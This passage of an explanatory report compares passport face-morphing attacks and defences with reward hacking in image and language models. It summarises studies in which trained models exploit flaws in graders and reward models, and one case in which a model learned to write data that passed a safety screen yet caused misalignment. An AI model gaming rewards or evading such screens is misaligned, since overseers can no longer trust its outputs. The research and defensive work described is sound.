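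Applicants abroad may have to travel much further. The German bill allows embassies and consulates to have cameras but states that some places will need other solutions. Ngan and Grother suggest authorising photographers at places such as town halls and post offices, provided that the staff are trained and vetted and send pictures directly to the authority. Most adult applicants in Europe already have to give their fingerprints in person, which reduces the extra burden.

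The cloud route has also raised privacy concerns, since a private company stores the photographs. The German government replied that certified providers must be under the jurisdiction of an EU country, encrypt pictures all the way from photographer to office, and release them only to authorised offices. They must normally delete a picture as soon as the office has retrieved it, and within six months in any case.

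Live capture can improve picture quality too. Before the change, up to 60% of the photographs submitted in some German municipalities failed the biometric requirements, but the offices accepted them anyway. A better photograph should score higher when compared with its rightful holder, so gates could use a stricter threshold without rejecting more genuine travellers. In Sweden, however, applicants complained that the pictures taken by official cameras did not look like them, and the wide-angle lenses could distort perspective. Officers allowed several retakes.

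### Whether live enrolment has reduced morphing

The benefits of live enrolment have not been measured well. Kalvet and colleagues interviewed senior passport officials in Sweden, Norway, Kosovo and Estonia, and found that none of the four had set targets for live enrolment or monitored whether it met them. They also found no public assessment of its benefits. Estonia had not introduced it to stop morphing; its main aims were better pictures and convenience.

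Germany's change is too recent to have produced much evidence, and the government has no baseline for comparison. In June 2026 it said it had no data on morphing in documents issued by German authorities. Police record suspected cases under document forgery, a category that includes other offences and had 87,969 cases in 2025, so morphing could disappear without visibly changing the total.

Surveys do not reliably show how common morphing incidents are. Biometric Update reported that in a survey at a NIST conference, ten of 112 respondents said they had each seen more than 200 incidents in 2024, and another six said they had each seen at least 50. If those incidents did not overlap, the total would exceed 2,300. That is far more than the iMARS survey suggested, so the two groups of respondents were probably counting different things.

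The case for live enrolment therefore rests on closing one route of attack. The argument is strong for that route, because an applicant who submits no photograph cannot submit a morph, but it does not show how many attackers give up and how many find another country or method.

An authority could get a rough estimate from its own archive. German offices keep a photograph at least until they issue a new document, and for up to five years after the old one expires. When people renew their passports under the new rules, the office could use a detector to compare each photograph it takes with the old one, then count how many pairs the detector flags. The office would also have to correct for false alarms and missed morphs, especially since the applicant would usually be the accomplice, which is the hardest case for two-image detectors.

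### When the authority cannot trust the photograph

Some countries will continue to accept photographs that applicants supply. Ngan and Grother, whose guide is mainly for these countries, advise each agency to set its detector's threshold according to its risk and the number of cases it can investigate. For example, an office that receives 10,000 applications a day and can investigate 20 of them needs a false alarm rate of at most 0.2%.

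For remote applications, they suggest making the detector more sensitive. If it flags a picture, the applicant has to go to a trusted site to have a new one taken. The agency doesn't need to prove that the original was a morph, because it won't use that picture. An honest applicant who is flagged loses some time but can still get a passport. This works only if people can reach a trusted site without much difficulty.

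A passport office can also combine several checks. Ngan and Grother's example uses a search of the whole photograph database, a comparison with the applicant's earlier photographs, and both single-image and two-image morph detection. If all of them suggest a morph, the agency may reject the application and require the applicant to appear in person. But the checks aren't independent, because three of them usually rely on face recognition. Ageing or surgery could make all three wrongly flag the same honest person.

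When single-image software flags an application, the guide recommends that an investigator first look for visible flaws. If the applicant sent a digital file, its metadata may include a date, location or editing history that conflicts with the application, although a careful attacker would alter the metadata. For a renewal, the investigator should retrieve all earlier photographs under the claimed name and compare them with the new one by eye and with software. The agency should then reject a suspect application, keep the documents as evidence and ask for a trusted photograph.

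A border officer cannot replace the photograph in the passport. The guide recommends taking a second live photograph, referring the traveller to a separate inspection, and running a single-image detector on the passport picture. The officer should also recalculate the first detection score, because the gate and the inspection office may have different versions of the software. Even then, an ambiguous face score may not establish who the traveller is.

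### Checking a fingerprint or iris

Some passports also store fingerprints or iris images. The accomplice usually has to give these in person, so the passport contains the accomplice's own prints even if its photograph is a morph. If the wanted person puts a finger on a reader at the gate, it should not match. A better face morph does not change this, so a second biometric is more useful than another face recogniser with similar weaknesses. It also protects against look-alikes, who can use a borrowed passport without a morph.

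Ngan and Grother recommend checking another biometric, where one is available, as a step in an investigation. A gate could also check it for every traveller, but this would require more equipment and more time per person. In either case, the border authority must be able to read the data stored for the second biometric, and some passports do not contain any. Sweden does not take fingerprints from children under six, and it issues only a temporary passport to someone whose fingers it cannot scan. Norway designed its system so that it could add iris images later, but it had not added them as of 2018.

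If officers let travellers through on the face match alone when a fingerprint reader fails, an attacker can try to make the reader fail. Travellers whose fingerprints cannot be read therefore need closer inspection, even though most such failures will not be deliberate.

### Routes that remain open

New rules for passport photographs don't change the photographs in passports already issued. A German passport issued from a printed photograph in July 2025 can remain valid until July 2035. In December 2025 the Bundesrat referred to more than 75 million existing identity documents. Most of them must predate the new rule, since Germany issues only about 11 million passports and identity cards a year. A gate that skips morph detection for passports from countries with live enrolment should therefore also check the date of issue.

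Borders also accept passports from many countries, so a strict country is still exposed to the weakest passport system it trusts. The buyers in the Slovenian cases were Albanians travelling to Canada, and live enrolment for Canadian passports would not have stopped them. Science Norway quotes Busch on a similar trade in Mali, where people who want to reach Europe buy a morphed passport belonging to a European citizen of about the same age and skin colour. Morphs can also reach passports through other identity systems, as Biometric Update's *Better policy not just innovation will protect against biometric morph attacks* notes.

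Kalvet and colleagues warn that an applicant could also deceive the camera with a mask, make-up or a photograph held in front of the face if the clerk is not paying attention. The risk is greater when nobody is watching. Prince, in *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, reports that people subverted live capture on phones for Australian electronic travel authorities, in some cases apparently with morphs. Fraunhofer IGD argues in *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* that Germany's new rule does not give complete security either and that offices still need software to detect manipulation. The institute develops such software, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the photographer route leaves a gap that detection could help close.

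These measures are less effective against corrupt staff. Vetting helps, as does having a different official compare the traveller's face with the passport when the traveller collects it. But a corrupt official would not need a morph, because they could put the wanted person's own photograph in a passport issued under the accomplice's name. The photograph would match the wanted person at the gate, and there would be no morph to detect. Comparing it with the accomplice's earlier photographs could expose the fraud, unless the same official also controls that check.

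## Image generators trained on face-similarity and preference scores

Developers who want a generator to draw a particular person often train it on the same kind of score that morphing attacks exploit. A user supplies a photograph of a woman and an instruction, such as "show her playing tennis", and the generator should produce a new picture of her. A face recogniser's similarity score is an easy way to check that the face is still hers. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes adding such a score to a generator's training because a general vision-language model had missed subtle changes in faces.

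### How a face score trains a generator

*UMO* (Cheng, Wu et al., 2025) trains two existing diffusion models this way. The generator removes noise up to a randomly chosen late step and predicts the finished picture from there. A recogniser then computes the cosine between the embeddings of the predicted face and the reference photograph. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise this score, using gradients passed back through the recogniser and the predicted picture. After many rounds with different people, the generator should also score higher on people outside its training data.

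When a picture contains several people, UMO pairs the generated faces with the reference photographs so that total similarity is highest. The reward then adds each face's similarity to its own reference and subtracts its similarity to the other references. A morph halfway between two references would gain nothing, since the two similarities would cancel.

Searching for a morph changes only one picture, but training changes the generator itself, so a shortcut that raises the score can spread to every picture it makes. MIPGAN was also limited to pictures that StyleGAN could already draw. Training removes that limit because a reward can change what the generator is able to draw.

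The developer's aim also differs from a morphing attacker's. A morph should not get a high similarity score, but here the user wants one. Problems arise because the score leaves out qualities such as expression, pose and visible defects.

### Rigid faces in generated video

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, trained models that turn a photograph and a written instruction into a short video. In these videos the face often changes until it no longer looks like the person, especially when it is small or moves a lot. They used ArcFace similarity as the reward and added two safeguards: a penalty for departing from the original model and a comparison with many views of the face. They then removed each safeguard in turn.

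| Training of the Wan 2.2 video model | Similarity to the input photograph | Videos judged too rigid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.578 | 7% |
| Face reward without the drift penalty | 0.754 | 58% |
| Face reward without the many views | 0.739 | 52% |
| Face reward with both safeguards | 0.694 | 10% |

The two versions with the highest similarity also copied the face from the input photograph most often. The faces they generated were stiff and barely responded to instructions, such as one to open the eyes. Every version had at least one of the two safeguards.

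Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, made these judgements by answering yes or no to whether each video was over-optimised. Shen and colleagues do not report checking its answers against human ones. They asked 96 volunteers to compare videos from the full method with videos from the untrained models. The volunteers preferred the full method for identity and rated the two about equally on motion and on following the text. Their ratings support the figures in the first and last rows, but the volunteers did not judge the two versions that lacked a safeguard.

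A second recogniser would not have revealed the problem. When Shen and colleagues measured the full method with CurricularFace, similarity rose from 0.581 to 0.699, almost exactly as it did with ArcFace. Rejection by a recogniser that wasn't used in optimization is a useful warning that an image is a morph. But a frozen copy of someone's face does show that person, so every competent recogniser should accept it.

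### Penalising drift and comparing many views

The drift penalty compares the model in training with a copy of the original. At each of the last few denoising steps, both models predict how to change the noisy video, and the penalty grows with the squared difference between their predictions. (Researchers call this KL regularisation, after a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) The penalty discourages good and bad changes to the model alike, so its weight matters a great deal.

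| Weight of the penalty relative to the reward | Similarity | Judged too rigid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.754 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.722 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.694 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.637 | 9% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 removed most of the rigidity and reduced similarity only a little. Raising it to 100 reduced similarity by twice as much, with almost no benefit. A developer who looked only at the similarity score would have set the weight to zero, so choosing it well requires another measure of quality.

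Under the second safeguard, each training example includes a real video of the person, and the reward is the average similarity between a generated frame and every frame of that video. Suppose the embeddings of two real frames have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A copy of one frame scores 1 against itself and 0.5 against the other, an average of 0.75. An embedding midway between them scores 0.87 against both, so copying a single view no longer gets the highest reward. A morph matches two pictures in the same way, except that they show different people. The average is still highest when every generated frame has the same central embedding, so the reward does not encourage variety, but it allows some because faces with different expressions can have similar embeddings.

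*DivRL* (2026) treats identity as a requirement to meet instead of a score to maximise. It rewards the generator for varied pictures and penalises it only when similarity falls below a threshold. The threshold was needed because rewarding variety alone, in an earlier stage, led the generator to produce random pictures that did not keep the subject consistent.

### Measuring likeness without rewarding copies

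Many evaluations of these generators have the same flaw as the simplest reward, because they measure similarity to the photograph the user supplied. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) found that generators which reproduced large parts of the reference could get almost perfect identity scores. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *WithAnyone*, therefore built a test with two real photographs of each person. The generator receives one as a reference and a text description of the other, which serves as the true answer. Their copying measure is

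(angle from generated face to true photograph − angle from generated face to reference) / angle between the two photographs

The measure is 1 for an exact copy of the reference and −1 for an exact match to the true photograph. UMO's average scores imply angles of about 63°, 43° and 59°, which give (63 − 43)/59 = 0.34, close to the reported average of 0.359. The table shows results for pictures of one person. Cheng and colleagues trained two generators, UNO and OmniGen2.

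| Generator | Similarity to reference | Similarity to true photograph | Copying measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.428 | 0.304 | 0.141 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.475 | 0.365 | 0.142 |
| UMO | 0.732 | 0.458 | 0.359 |
| WithAnyone | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |

The two real photographs had an average similarity of 0.521, so UMO's pictures matched the reference better than a real second photograph did. The face reward did improve likeness, since similarity to the true photograph also rose. But UMO was worse at following instructions, scoring 6.56 on another benchmark, compared with 7.72 for UNO and 8.64 for OmniGen2.

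WithAnyone matched the true photograph as well as UMO did, while copying the reference far less. In one phase of its training, half the examples paired the reference with a different photograph of the same person, and the identity loss measured similarity to that second photograph, so copying the reference was a poor way to reduce the loss. This method requires several photographs of each person, which most face collections lack, so Xu and colleagues gathered about 400 for each of some 3,000 people. *AnyPhoto* (2026) has since adopted similarity to the true photograph as its main identity measure, and *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) compares each output with several photographs of the subject.

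### Selecting pictures instead of training the generator

A developer can also leave the generator unchanged, make many pictures and keep those that score best. *Pick, Don't Push* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with training the generator. The score came from a facial-expression recognition network, so the results apply to identity scores only by analogy. Two other expression networks served as held-out judges, and a vision-language model checked each picture for visible defects.

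| Method | Similarity, known judge | Similarity, unseen judges | Pictures free of defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 0.52 | 0.48–0.51 | 67% |
| Best 8 of 128 pictures | 0.91 | 0.67–0.69 | 66% |
| Five ways of training on the score | 0.99 | 0.66–0.80 | 0–6% |

Training raised the scores from unseen judges at least as much as selection did, but it also introduced defects into nearly all the pictures. The three networks had learned from the same labelled photographs and probably missed the same flaws. Agreement among judges of one kind is therefore weak evidence about qualities that none of them measures. Selection avoided the defects because it could choose only pictures that the generator would have made anyway.

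The comparison is somewhat unfair to training because the researchers kept the version from each training method with the highest score from the known judge. Stopping earlier might have preserved more good pictures. A sixth method, which changed fewer weights, reached a similarity of only 0.75, but 35% of its pictures were free of defects.

### Preference scores and distorted objects

Most reward models for images predict which picture people would prefer or how well a picture fits its caption. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on three such scores. HPS predicts human preference, Grounding DINO detects whether the requested objects are present, and ORM is a language model that judges whether the picture matches the caption.

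Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours, and several quality measures began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The other two rewards produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Hong and colleagues also found bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that merged into each other under all three rewards.

Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training steadier, but the colours were still too strong and the distortions remained. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a second score can help. Training a generator only on CLIP, which measures how well a picture fits its text, raised its CLIP score by 7% in 400 steps but lowered two human-preference scores by 3% and 4%. A combined reward would have reflected those drops, but it cannot reflect a fault that none of its component scores detects.

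Hong and colleagues tested for such a blind spot with 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one distorted picture. They counted a tie as half a correct answer. The table shows results for five of the eight existing scorers they tested, including the best and the worst, and for ArtifactReward, the scorer they built.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher | Accuracy |
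|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Scorers with similar accuracy can have different faults. HPS always scored one picture in a pair higher, but almost half the time it was the distorted one. Grounding DINO usually gave both pictures the same score, but in the 59 pairs where its scores differed, it scored the clean picture higher 46 times. Equal scores neither reward a generator for distortion nor penalise it.

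There is better evidence that these rewards fail to remove distortions than that they cause them. Hong and colleagues show examples and report that ArtifactReward's scores did not meaningfully improve during training, but they do not count distorted pictures before and after training. GPT-4o rated the smaller Janus-Pro model's pictures as more realistic after training on any of the rewards. For the larger model, training on HPS lowered the realism rating from 0.55 to 0.47.

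### Whether an artefact scorer would last

ArtifactReward prompts a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, with a question about unrealistic artefacts in a picture. The score is the probability that the model answers "no". The question was simple at first, and software repeatedly reworded it to separate about 200 clean and distorted pictures more reliably. Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate set of pairs for the final test, so the 80% figure may be too high.

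ArtifactReward did help as an additional reward. Adding it to HPS raised GPT-4o's realism rating for the smaller model from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55. The model wasn't trained to raise GPT-4o's ratings, so the gain in realism probably didn't come only from exploiting flaws in ArtifactReward. *Pick, Don't Push* used the same scorer and found that people agreed with its verdict on 96% of 400 pictures, but no generator in that study had been trained against it.

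Hong and colleagues never used ArtifactReward as the only reward, and other results suggest that a generator trained on it alone for long would learn to exploit it. *Wan-R1* (2026) used the same family of model to judge whether a generated video solved a maze, and the generator learned to exploit the judge. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tried several kinds of automated grader on pictures of people in new clothes. A pass-or-fail checklist led to blurred fabric, since smooth cloth has fewer details to get wrong, and a single overall score led to saturated colours.

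An image generator could take a similar shortcut to a high ArtifactReward score by producing nearly empty pictures, which contain no distorted objects. Rewards for matching the caption would counter this particular shortcut, which is a reason to use the scorer only alongside them. Testing whether the combination keeps working would require longer training runs, with people counting the defects at intervals.

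### Updating the reward model during training

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the reward model staying fixed while the generator keeps changing. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), Mao, Chen and colleagues let both change. Their method, Adv-GRPO, compares the average score of the generator's pictures with that of a set of high-quality reference pictures. If the generator's average is higher, the researchers treat this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the reward model to score the reference pictures above the generated ones. The generator then continues training against the updated reward model.

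They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore, another model of human preference. Twelve expert evaluators compared pictures for 100 prompts and preferred the image quality from Adv-GRPO to that from a fixed reward 70% of the time. The generator's final PickScore was almost the same either way, at 22.78 and 22.82, up from 21.70 before training. With a drift penalty, it reached only 21.84, a gain about an eighth as large. In the video study, by contrast, a well-chosen penalty preserved most of the improvement, though Mao and colleagues regard the penalty's weight as hard to set.

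Some of PickScore's bias remained after the updates. Evaluators preferred the trained generator's aesthetics to the original's, but the trained generator tended to produce lower-quality images.

The method also depends heavily on its reference pictures, which came from another generator, Qwen-Image. The updated reward model learns what distinguishes that generator's pictures, and this may differ from what people like. If the trained generator became better than Qwen-Image, the method would treat the improvement as reward hacking.

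Updating a reward model is like retraining a morph detector on new attacks. But the developer has a large advantage over a passport office, because the developer owns the generator, sees every picture it makes and can respond within the same training run. *SHIFT* (2026) applies the idea of updating the reward model to motion in generated video.

### Biases that optimisation amplifies

A reward model can also make a generator's pictures worse by accurately reproducing the preferences in its training data. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how optimizing for several popular reward models changes pictures of people. They kept each generator fixed and adjusted the starting noise of one picture at a time to raise its score, so this was a search, like the searches for morphs. With PickScore, the share of pictures that an automatic filter flagged as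 sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

To test whether optimization changed the race of the faces, the researchers chose starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt asked only for a doctor. They then raised the score without changing the prompt. Optimizing for HPS turned 89.2% of the non-White faces White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Faces that began as White mostly stayed White.

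Software classified each face by which of eight groups of real portraits it most resembled, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But two other results make it unlikely that the classifier alone produced the pattern. Faces kept their original classification more often when the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them. And on existing pictures that differed mainly in race and gender, HPS and ImageReward gave White people the highest average scores, even for captions such as "dishonest". *Bias at the End of the Score* also found that scores for pictures of workers tended to follow the actual share of women in each occupation, which suggests that the models partly reward what is typical.

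*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that individual raters favoured pictures with attractive faces and that reward models appear to have learned this preference from them. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its raters' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. A reward model that predicted those raters' choices more accurately would also reproduce their bias more accurately. Retraining it on reference pictures, as Adv-GRPO does, would help only if those pictures did not also overrepresent attractive faces.

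## Reward models and automated graders for language models

Developers use reward models on text in the same two ways as on pictures. The simpler is best-of-n selection, which generates n answers with an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### How a score steers a language model

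In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and the training software compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6. The average is 4, so training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the other two alone. Repeating this over many questions also changes how the model answers new ones.

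Most developers add a drift penalty like the one in the video study. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the usual objective:

average reward − λ × KL(trained model, original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model gives a particular answer 1% of the time and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

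For best-of-n selection, the same measure is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. Selection therefore moves away from the original model slowly, even with a lot of computation.

### The 2022 overoptimization curve

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of an experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of people and treated its output, the gold score, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model while tracking the gold score. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

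With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed one of two formulas:

best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means further optimization does more harm. Both depend on the reward model. The table applies the first formula with the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
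|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Selecting from ten answers gives most of the possible gain, and with 24 million answers the selected one is no better than a random one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. Results for single questions follow the average less closely. For a riddle about what is full of holes but holds water, the answer that the small reward model scored highest out of ten was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring answer out of a hundred described a tornado. The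 small reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34.

Larger reward models produced a weaker decline. A drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. This result may not be general, because a well-chosen penalty removed most of the rigid faces in the video study. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend on their training settings, and that the formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

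The gold score comes from a learned judge, the large reward model, so the experiment cannot reveal faults that this model shares with the small ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as its gold standard, so it has the same limitation.

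### The September 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

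In this argument, the quality of each answer is a random draw from a bell curve. The best of m draws exceeds the average by at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so a developer cannot use the data to identify an answer better than the best of those. The allowed divergence, K, sets a separate limit of √(2K) standard deviations. The lower of the two limits applies, so a developer with little data gains nothing from a longer search.

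Under this rule, returns grow very slowly with more data. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55.

The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 questions, the researchers generated 8,192 answers and found the number of answers at which the gold score peaked. With the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The experiments therefore support slow growth much more strongly than they support √log M specifically, although √log M did fit better with the larger reward models.

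The formula levels off once K exceeds log M but does not fall. In the underlying theory, a longer search is never harmful if the reward model makes perfect use of its data. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured requires a reward model that is wrong about the answers it scores highest.

### When the true score falls

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The language model writes one poor answer only 2% of the time, but that answer gets the highest reward. Best-of-n selection therefore picks it whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 2% of the time with one sample, 48% with 32 and 87% with 100. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the fault, because it affects so few answers.

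An imperfect reward model need not have a fault of this kind. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by score does no harm. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that average quality under best-of-n selection can fall as n grows only if a higher score goes with lower quality somewhere among the answers. They also analyze the case where the score equals the true quality plus a random error.

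| Errors in the score | Average quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Bell-shaped | keeps rising |
| Large errors somewhat more common (Laplace) | rises, then levels off |
| Extreme errors fairly common (heavy-tailed) | returns to that of a random answer |
| Bell-shaped, but widest for bad answers | can fall below that of a random answer |

A very high score can come from an excellent answer or from a large scoring error. If the errors follow a bell curve, huge ones are so rare that a higher score still indicates a better answer. But if extreme errors are fairly common, the top score almost always results from one and is a poor guide to quality.

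To see how often real reward models fail, Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring answers were no worse than average. The six failures were all in programming. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two answers, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing among 32. Three others lowered accuracy however many answers they chose from. One of these was Nemotron-340B, a very large model whose choice from 32 programs was correct 7.6 percentage points less often than a random program.

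The answers and scores come from a 2024 benchmark, so newer reward models may do better. But 32 answers are too few to expose rare faults. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of answers would affect about 3% of selections from 32 answers and about 63% of selections from 1,000.

Experiments with larger n have found failures outside programming. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer school mathematics problems. When a reward model chose among the answers, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%. *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a smaller experiment, often found the same rise and fall. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used a verifier to choose which lines of reasoning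 to continue. This did better than plain repeated sampling with few samples but worse with many.

The morphing studies show no comparable fall. In Kelly and colleagues' search, the unseen recognisers' scores had levelled off by the last step but had not fallen. In the mathematics experiments the true score fell, and since each answer is either right or wrong, a biased second judge cannot explain the result. The difference may arise because a morph search aims for the midpoint between two embeddings and cannot improve its score after reaching it, whereas a reward model usually has no such endpoint, so a search can continue towards increasingly strange answers. A longer morph search might also have shown a fall.

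### Graders that give credit too easily

For open-ended questions, many developers use an automated grader with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the grader marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on medical and science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. For comparison, a panel of three much stronger models marked the same answers.

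The grader's scores rose steeply while the panel's levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. Over training, the share of these that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The grader typically accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a statement that the answer only implied, or mistook a related topic for the specific claim. With a stronger grader, the share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend.

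The panel score leveled off, but the answers were getting worse on HealthBench, a separate medical test, where the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its improvement after its peak. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same weak grader and saw a steeper fall on science questions, where a stronger judge's score dropped from 67.5% to about 46%. A constant bias in either judge could not explain why the stronger judge's score fell while the weak grader's rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the stronger judge's errors during training could explain it, but the trained model's answers had also become repetitive and template-like.

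Models learn to exploit some grader faults sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader known faults, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The trained model exploited the fault in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It usually started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training reinforced the two together. A model trained with the self-praise bonus also became worse at following instructions, scoring 23.7 on a test where a model trained without the bonus scored 33.3.

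Other graders fail even when no model has been trained against them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, sometimes marked minimal replies as correct. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues tested a program that gave the same output every time, and it won surprisingly many comparisons on some automated benchmarks. According to *Rewarding Curse* (2025), reward models can worsen results on simple mathematics questions and have trouble recognising uncommon wrong answers.

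A search over prompts can also exploit a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which changing the prompt raised the measured match between a model's explanations and the desired ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the wording of the desired explanations and was no better at identifying defects. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026), a model that could practise against a safety screen for training data eventually wrote data that passed the screen and still made another model misaligned.

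### Counterparts to the passport defences

Each of the main defences against morphs has a rough equivalent for graded answers.

| Defence against morphs | Equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|
| Single-image detector | a second model that looks for signs of gaming |
| Trusted second photograph | a reference answer or independently obtained evidence |
| Live enrolment | evidence that the graded model cannot write or edit |
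| Several recognisers | several reward models or graders |
| Retraining on new morphs | retraining the judge on answers that fooled it |

The equivalents have had very unequal tests. Some experiments cover only best-of-n selection, which is a weaker search than training.

### A second model that looks for gaming

Yu, Wu and Block built a detector that learns only from typical answers, much as one-class morph detectors learn only from genuine photographs. A small network learns to predict how the reward model represents an answer internally. It predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and poorly for unusual ones, so the method subtracts the prediction error from the reward. The network was trained only on school mathematics. The table gives accuracy when choosing from 512 answers.

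| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the fall in performance on the school mathematics test. In the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, so some of the penalty's success came from overriding a poor reward model. A developer with a better reward model would gain less from the penalty, which could also reject a good answer for being unusual.

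The language model stayed fixed, so the detector was not tested against a model trained on the combined score. Such training could find answers that score well on the reward model and also pass the detector. Morph detectors have the same gap in their testing.

Wang and colleagues looked for gaming in training records rather than in single answers. Their detector is a language-model agent that compares answers from early and late in a run, proposes what has changed and then checks the proposal with calculations. It found the gaming in all six runs where the model had exploited the planted fault. The best version of the detector dated the start of the gaming to within 16 steps in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the gaming in all three medical runs.

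A self-praising answer may look acceptable on its own, but it stands out when compared with what the same model wrote a few hundred training steps earlier. The earlier answers serve the same purpose as the trusted photograph in two-image detection. However, the false alarm rate of this comparison could not be measured because all six runs contained gaming. A developer needs that rate as much as a passport office does, since each false alarm could halt an expensive training run for no reason.

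### Reference answers and independent evidence

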